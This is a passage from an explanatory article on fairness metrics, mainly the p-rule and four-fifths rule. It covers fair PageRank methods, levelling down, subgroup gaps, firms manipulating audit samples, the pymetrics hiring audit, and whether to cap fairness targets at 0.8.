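The most troubling result comes from the Twitter network, where the protected group is one political side and the algorithm predicts membership of the other. Every account is on one side or the other, so an AUC of 1 means that every unprotected account scores above every protected one.

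With the sweep step, capped FairEdit had an AUC of 1.00 with all four algorithms, and p-rules of 0.83, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.86. All four rankings pass the four-fifths threshold, but each places nearly all of one political side above the other.

The p-rule for scores compares averages, so it can be high even when every protected account ranks below every unprotected one. If every unprotected account scores 0.0100 and every protected one 0.0083, the p-rule is 0.83. A platform that promoted the 1,000 highest-scoring accounts would promote nobody from the protected group, so the ordinary p-rule of its decisions would be 0. The unedited ranking separated the two groups almost as completely, with an AUC of 0.98 for one PageRank setting, but its p-rule was 0.13. The capped method raised the ratio by bringing the two groups' scores closer together without changing which group came first.

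With that PageRank setting, uncapped FairEdit had an AUC of 0.45 and a p-rule of 0.99, so its ranking mixed the two groups. On the Twitter network, a high AUC means that the ranking separates the groups well, but the overall averages treat it as a sign of quality. Without Twitter, capped FairEdit's lead in AUC with the sweep step falls from 0.06 to about 0.02.

### Methods that guarantee a target

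Later methods aim for an exact level of fairness, so they need no weight. Most of them control the protected group's share of the total score. *Fairness-Aware PageRank* (Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues, 2021) introduced this measure and suggested that a developer could set the share to follow the 80% rule.

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2023), in *Graph Neural Network Surrogates of Fair Graph Filtering*, give a formula that converts between this share and the p-rule for scores. If the protected group has a fraction s of the nodes and the lower average score, a p-rule of τ corresponds to a share of

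s·τ / (1 − s + s·τ)

For a group with 20% of the nodes, a p-rule of 0.8 means the group receives 16.7% of the total score. The p-rule reaches 1 at a share of 20% and falls below 0.8 again above 23.8%, where the other group has the lower average score. The four-fifths condition therefore requires the sum of the group's scores to stay within a range. This constraint is convex and much easier to enforce than one on a ratio of selection rates.

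Krasanakis and Papadopoulos also moved away from weighted objectives because they found the weight hard to choose. Their new method rescales the two groups' scores to the required shares as its last step, and trains a small neural network to keep the result close to the original ranking. They tested it on five networks with a target p-rule of 1, which it reached with all eight algorithms. On the three networks where they measured AUC, the average AUC never fell by more than 0.01, while simple rescaling lowered it by 0.014 to 0.024.

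The two studies probably measured different things, so this result, full parity at a smaller loss than any capped method had in 2021, may not be an improvement. Rescaling has a p-rule of 1.000 in the 2023 results and 0.68 in the 2021 results, which suggests that the 2023 figures cover all the nodes, including those with starting values. The 2023 results still weaken the usual argument for stopping at 0.8, that closing the last part of the gap causes the largest loss.

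Not every method can reach every target. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues' first approach keeps the links unchanged and changes where PageRank's random walks restart. It can reach the target only if restarting from some node gives the protected group at most the target share and restarting from some node gives it at least that share. Wang, Zhou and Gionis (2025), in *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting*, instead reweight the existing links. If 15% of steps restart at a random node, a group with 20% of the nodes always gets between 3% and 88% of the total score, however the links are weighted. Their problem is also non-convex, so the method finds a local optimum that may miss the target.

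*FairRARI* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) guarantees that the fairness target is met. PageRank computes its scores by repeating one update until the scores settle. After every update, FairRARI replaces the scores with the closest set that meets the fairness requirement. Kariotakis and Konar prove that the scores always settle on a single answer for any closed convex requirement. If the links run both ways, this is also the best answer that meets the requirement, by the measure that ordinary PageRank optimises. The method handles more than two groups, and in tests on 22 datasets it took at most 10% longer than ordinary PageRank.

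Kariotakis and Konar compared FairRARI with correcting the scores once at the end, on a network of books about politics. One group had 47% of the total score, and the target was 90%. Both methods reached the target, but the single correction gave 37 of the other group's 49 books a score of zero, while FairRARI gave every book a positive score. Because a target for a group's total does not protect its individual members, they also offer a version that sets a minimum score for chosen nodes.

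The standard version of FairRARI fixes each group's share exactly, so a developer who entered 16.7% for the group with 20% of the nodes would lower that group's share if it were already 19%. A capped objective would not lower it in this way. Because FairRARI accepts any closed convex requirement, the developer could instead enter a range of 16.7% to 23.8%, which would leave any ranking already inside it unchanged.

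The guarantee applies to total scores, so FairRARI could also produce a ranking that places one group entirely above the other. Kariotakis and Konar's main experiments use no starting group and measure how far the scores and the order move from ordinary PageRank, so they do not show whether FairRARI would predict community membership better than a capped objective. Developers can run part of that comparison with pygrank, the software library behind the 2020 and 2021 experiments. Its *Fairness* documentation covers fair versions of PageRank and a function that computes the p-rule.

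## What a passing ratio does not guarantee

Federal agencies wrote the four-fifths rule to check decisions that employers had already made. Developers who use a constraint or a capped objective apply the same ratio earlier, while building a system. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, accept the ratio as a starting point for judging past decisions but think it works badly as a goal for developers.

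### From a check to a target

When a court examines past hiring, the applicants and decisions are fixed, and a low ratio is a reason to ask the employer for an explanation. When a developer optimises for the ratio, a program closes the gap without anyone having to work out why it arose. Psychologists who design selection tests also calculate the ratio in advance, but they weigh it against the test's validity and the needs of the job. A program doesn't, so it may reach 0.8 by relying heavily on where applicants went to school, unless the developer thought to forbid it. According to Raghavan and Kim, hiring vendors often do something similar by hand, removing the features that contribute most to the gap and rebuilding the model until it passes.

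The p-rule also depends on the people in the test data. Suppose the lender whose cutoffs of 0.527 and 0.466 gave a p-rule of 0.8 uses the same cutoffs in another city, where group B's chances of repaying range from 0 to 0.70 instead of 0 to 0.75. It then approves 33.4% of group B, and the p-rule falls to 0.71. Raghavan and Kim conclude that a firm cannot certify a model with a single test, and has to test it again in each place it uses the model.

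A firm can also pick data that raise its ratio, for example by adding well-qualified members of the protected group. Sometimes nobody can say which data are right. If software searches a website's profiles and recommends ten people to a recruiter, the pool could be everyone on the site, everyone in the industry or everyone with the right qualifications, and each choice gives a different ratio. A regulator can't solve this by keeping one standard dataset, because different models need different inputs, such as interview videos or questionnaire answers.

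Raghavan and Kim still want auditors to calculate selection rates. Because the ratio ignores past records, biased records can't distort it. If managers have underrated women, a model that copies their ratings will look accurate, and its low ratio may be the only warning. For audits before deployment, they would add the model's accuracy, overall and within each group, and a check that people with the same score go on to do equally well whatever their group. Developers can calculate these because they know the outcomes in their training data. Raghavan and Kim also argue that passing an audit should not protect a firm from later lawsuits, since immunity would give it more reason to manipulate the audit.

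### Raising the ratio by selecting fewer people

The lender that approved 60 of 100 unprotected applicants and 21 of 50 protected ones can pass the four-fifths threshold just by rejecting eight more unprotected applicants, because 0.42 / 0.52 is 0.81. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this *levelling down*, where a better-off group loses something and the worse-off group gains nothing.

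Their main example is software that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Doctors could flag more Black patients whose risk is uncertain, which would catch more cancers but also lead to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remained, they could close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, but the miss rates would then match only because the software missed more cancers among white patients.

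Programs that maximise accuracy under a fairness constraint tend to lower one group's approval rate as well as raise the other's, because changing the least certain decisions in both groups closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy. In the worked example with 1,000 applicants per group, the lender turned down 27 members of group A it would otherwise have approved, and approved 45 more members of group B. If it had a fixed amount to lend, refusing some people would free money for others. If it could lend to everyone who qualified, the 27 refusals would help nobody in group B. It could instead leave group A's approval rate at 50% and raise group B's to 40%, which also gives a p-rule of 0.8 but would reduce utility by 1.0% instead of 0.7%.

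Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend constraints of this second kind, which set a minimum rate for every group, so that a system gains nothing by lowering anyone's rate. But a minimum does not limit the gap between groups. A minimum of 40% for group B, for instance, would allow any rate for group A. They also accept levelling down in some cases, such as when it removes an unjustified advantage. For example, a college that has spent lavishly on men's sport may be unable to afford the same for women, and may have to set a lower standard for both.

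Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, trained a neural network on the Adult census data, then applied several fairness methods tuned to give similar accuracy and p-rules. The original network selected 27.9% of men and 8.8% of women. One method, which changes the decisions the network is least sure of, cut the men's rate to 9.3% and left the women's at 8.8%. Another, which trains on a transformed version of the data, selected 17.4% of men and 17.9% of women. Both had p-rules above 0.9 and accuracy of about 82%, but the second selected nearly twice as many people.

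*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) reports that, depending on the method, the unprivileged group's selection rate rose by a large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and the privileged group's fell by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%. A developer cannot tell from the ratio which of these happened. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial examples from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 and found that parity came from raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. They could not tell whether the losses were necessary, and they criticise the field for usually reporting only the gap between groups. Reporting both selection rates alongside the p-rule would at least show where the change came from.

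### Who gets selected within a group

The p-rule depends only on each group's selection rate, not on which members of the group a system selects. Krco and colleagues compared the people whose decisions changed under different fairness methods on five datasets. On every dataset, fewer than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them. Retraining the same method could also affect different people. On Adult, Agarwal and colleagues' method changed about 19% of decisions in an average run, but only 0.06% of people had their decision changed in all ten runs. This is probably partly because the method chooses at random among several models for each person.

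In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) measured whether fairness methods keep people in the same order. They used *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of people the same way, 0 when they agree on half the pairs, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. On Adult, Feldman and colleagues' repair gave a tau of 0.73 among women, so about one pair in seven swapped places. The repair preserves the order of each feature within a group, but the model trained on the repaired features still ranked the women differently.

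The method that trains on transformed data did much worse in these tests. Its tau was 0.002 among women and 0.034 among men, so its ranking within each group was almost unrelated to the original one. It selected only 0.5% of people, although 24% of people in the data had high incomes. Its accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 80.6% for the original model, and the gap between the groups' selection rates was half a percentage point. Judged only by accuracy and the gap, it might have seemed a reasonable compromise. Its p-rule would have been low, though, because half a point is a large relative difference when selection rates are this small. Goethals and colleagues used default settings. Krco and colleagues tested a tuned version, which was far more useful.

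If past managers underrated some women more than others, a fairer system should rank the women differently. But Goethals and colleagues prove that reordering makes sense only if there is bias within groups, and that without it group-specific cutoffs are the best remedy. American employers can't use such cutoffs on employment tests, so to reach 0.8 they have to turn to methods that may reorder people for no good reason, like the model that favoured women with long hair.

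The order of candidates' scores also matters when a pass mark is only the first stage of selection. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 41 of 100 women pass a screening test, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer then hires the 20 highest scorers, and 17 of them are men, the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.18. The same problem occurred with the Twitter ranking that passed 0.8 while placing nearly all of one political side above the other.

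### Groups within groups

A system can have equal approval rates by sex and by race while approving Black men much less often than Black women. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of four groups and approves 70 white men, 30 white women, 30 Black men and 70 Black women. The approval rate is 50% for men, for women, for Black applicants and for white applicants, so the p-rule is 1 for sex and 1 for race. Across the four groups it is 30/70, or about 0.43.

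Krco and colleagues found a similar failure by age. The methods they tuned for equal selection rates on the Adult dataset all had p-rules of 0.9 or more overall. When they split the data into ten age bands, the p-rule was generally below 0.5 for people under 26, though one method did slightly better. Part of the reason may be that few people that young earn over $50,000, and the ratio is sensitive when selection rates are low.

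Developers can add a constraint for every combination of groups, but the combinations soon become too small to measure reliably. In New York City's example audit, the lowest ratio came from a group of 17 women. Tight constraints on such groups may make the program fit chance patterns in the sample, but without a constraint, nothing in the objective protects them. It seems sensible to constrain the larger combinations and report the smaller ones with their margins of error.

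### Samples chosen to pass

A firm whose system fails can also pass by changing the evidence instead of the system. If the lender gives an auditor its records but omits 10 of the 29 protected applicants it rejected, the protected group's approval rate becomes 21 out of 40, or 0.525, and the p-rule rises from 0.70 to 0.875.

An auditor with the full records could notice that the sample is unusual. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) tested how much a dishonest firm could raise its p-rule without being caught. They looked for the smallest change to a dataset that would raise its p-rule. One method draws selected members of the protected group more often and selected members of the other group less often. They then drew samples from the altered data and used seven statistical tests to check whether each sample resembled the original data.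 The table gives the highest p-rule they reached while still passing every test.

| What the model predicts | p-rule in the full data | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income over $50,000 (Adult) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
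| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public insurance coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | None |

Firms that start just below the threshold can cheat most easily, since a small change is enough. Fraud is an exception because it affects only about 1% of people, so altering a few records changes the ratio greatly. Doubling the sample made cheating harder on every dataset. Lafargue and colleagues therefore recommend using large samples, running several different tests, and giving auditors the full data instead of only what the firm sends. Their tests assume that the firm knows which checks it will face. Many real firms would need less skill, because an auditor who has only the sample can't compare it with the full data.

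A firm could also pass honestly and then change its model. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a firm that must keep giving the same answers for the people in the audit but can treat everyone else differently. It computes the most biased model that would still match those answers, and tests whether auditors can limit this bias by choosing whom to include rather than picking at random. Checking live decisions from time to time would address the problem more directly.

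### A vendor that tuned its models to 0.8

The company pymetrics scores job applicants for employers, largely from how they play short computer games, and it built the four-fifths rule into its development process. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues report in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that the company said it tested each candidate model by its lowest ratio between groups and, if necessary, retrained it before giving it to a client.

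The auditors, from Northeastern University, had the company's cooperation. Their *Algorithm Audits* page describes such work as checking whether a system does what its owner claims and whether it has hidden problems that could cause bias. They found that the software applied the four-fifths test as the company had described, and published the results in 2021 in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

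The pymetrics audit is useful evidence about the process, and few vendors had allowed outsiders to look so closely. But it measured pymetrics against a standard the company had picked. A correct four-fifths test doesn't show that the games predict good work, that the ratio will hold for a new client's applicants, or that employers' final choices are fair. Four of the paper's eight authors were pymetrics employees, so it is weaker independent evidence than the word "audit" suggests. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early public audits and the incentives behind them, and warned that hiring algorithms may not be fairer without meaningful standards.

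Harver, another hiring-software company, has since bought pymetrics. A white paper on Harver's website in 2023 said that pymetrics debiases each algorithm "to ensure we are compliant with EEOC regulations". Passing the four-fifths rule has never ensured compliance, and the EEOC is now trying to rescind the rule. The lowest pymetrics ratio by race in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* was 0.90, which is reassuring, but the ratios are averages over many applicants, and a worker who sues would challenge the results for a particular job.

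### Whether stopping at 0.8 forgoes a better model

A vendor that retrains a model only until it passes may miss an equally accurate one with a higher ratio. Suppose a longer search would have produced 20 such models with ratios from 0.75 to 0.95. A threshold of 0.8 rejects the lowest few and treats the rest alike. If the employer uses a model that barely passes, a worker could point to the 0.95 model as a less discriminatory alternative at the last step of a disparate-impact case.

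Developers find models that are fairer with no loss of accuracy. On data about bank customers, Krco and colleagues' original network was 89.8% accurate with a p-rule of 0.55, and one fairness method raised these to 90.6% and 0.81. Raghavan and Kim count this as a benefit of testing selection rates, because the prospect of a lawsuit pushes firms to look for such models. With a fixed threshold, firms lose this incentive once their model reaches it.

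How much a model can improve above the threshold depends on which prediction the p-rule counts. On credit card data, Krco and colleagues report a p-rule of 0.85 for the original network and 0.99 for another model with the same accuracy, 81.6%, which seems to be a clear argument against a cap. However, the network put only 17% of men and 15% of women in the counted class. Only about 22% of the cardholders defaulted, so a model that predicted repayment for so few people could not be 81.6% accurate, and the ratio must compare predicted defaults. When predicted repayments are counted instead, the original network's p-rule was already 0.97, which left little to improve.

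Whether a cap reduces utility depends on how close a system is to the trade-off curve. The lender with the best possible cutoffs at a ratio of 0.8 would lose about 2% of its utility by moving to 0.95, so it has no equally profitable alternative at the higher ratio. Most trained models are not on the curve and may be able to reach a higher ratio without losing utility. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) turns this into a statistical test. It defines a less discriminatory alternative as an algorithm that is at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. The default assumption is that no such alternative exists unless the data show otherwise, so a firm with few records will usually pass.

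Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that numbers alone cannot settle what counts as one, especially without fresh data. Anyone with a lender's old records can write a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid. That rule would outperform every real model on those records but be useless for the next applicant. They conclude that the law needs a standard based on what a firm could reasonably have found. In 2024, Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation of America asked regulators to make clear that lenders need to search for and use less discriminatory algorithms. A lender under such a duty could not defend a ratio of 0.8 just by showing that it had reached its target.

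Raghavan and Kim note that very few workers win at the last step of a disparate impact case, so an employer may face more risk at the first, where courts often use significance tests. If an employer has 1,000 applicants in each group and selects 50% of one and 40% of the other, the ratio is 0.8, but the gap is about 4.5 standard errors, far above the usual limit of about two. With rates of 50% and 47.5%, the ratio is 0.95 and the gap is about 1.1 standard errors. A system exactly at the 0.8 threshold is therefore much easier to challenge in court than one well above it.

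### The case for a fixed target

Outsiders can easily check whether a model meets a fixed target. To check that no better model exists, they would have to repeat the developer's search, and no search covers every possible model. With a fixed target, the developer also knows when the work is finished. Its simplicity makes the target easier to manipulate, but a vague duty to be as fair as possible is hard to enforce.

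The target also limits how much utility a system gives up and how many people it treats differently because of their group. With 1,000 applicants per group, the lender changes 72 decisions to reach a p-rule of 0.8 and 167 to reach 1. Going from 0.8 to 1 includes refusing 44 more members of group A, whose chances of repaying are between 53% and 57%. Someone who thinks each of these refusals needs its own justification has a good reason to stop at 0.8 or earlier. In hiring, the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci* supports the same conclusion.

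This argument supports limiting adjustments that help one group at another's expense. It does not apply when a developer collects better data, drops a requirement the job doesn't need, or finds an equally accurate model that selects more protected applicants without using group membership. A capped objective does not distinguish between these cases, because it gives no reward for any improvement above 0.8. A smaller reward above the cap would at least encourage improvements that reduce utility by almost nothing.
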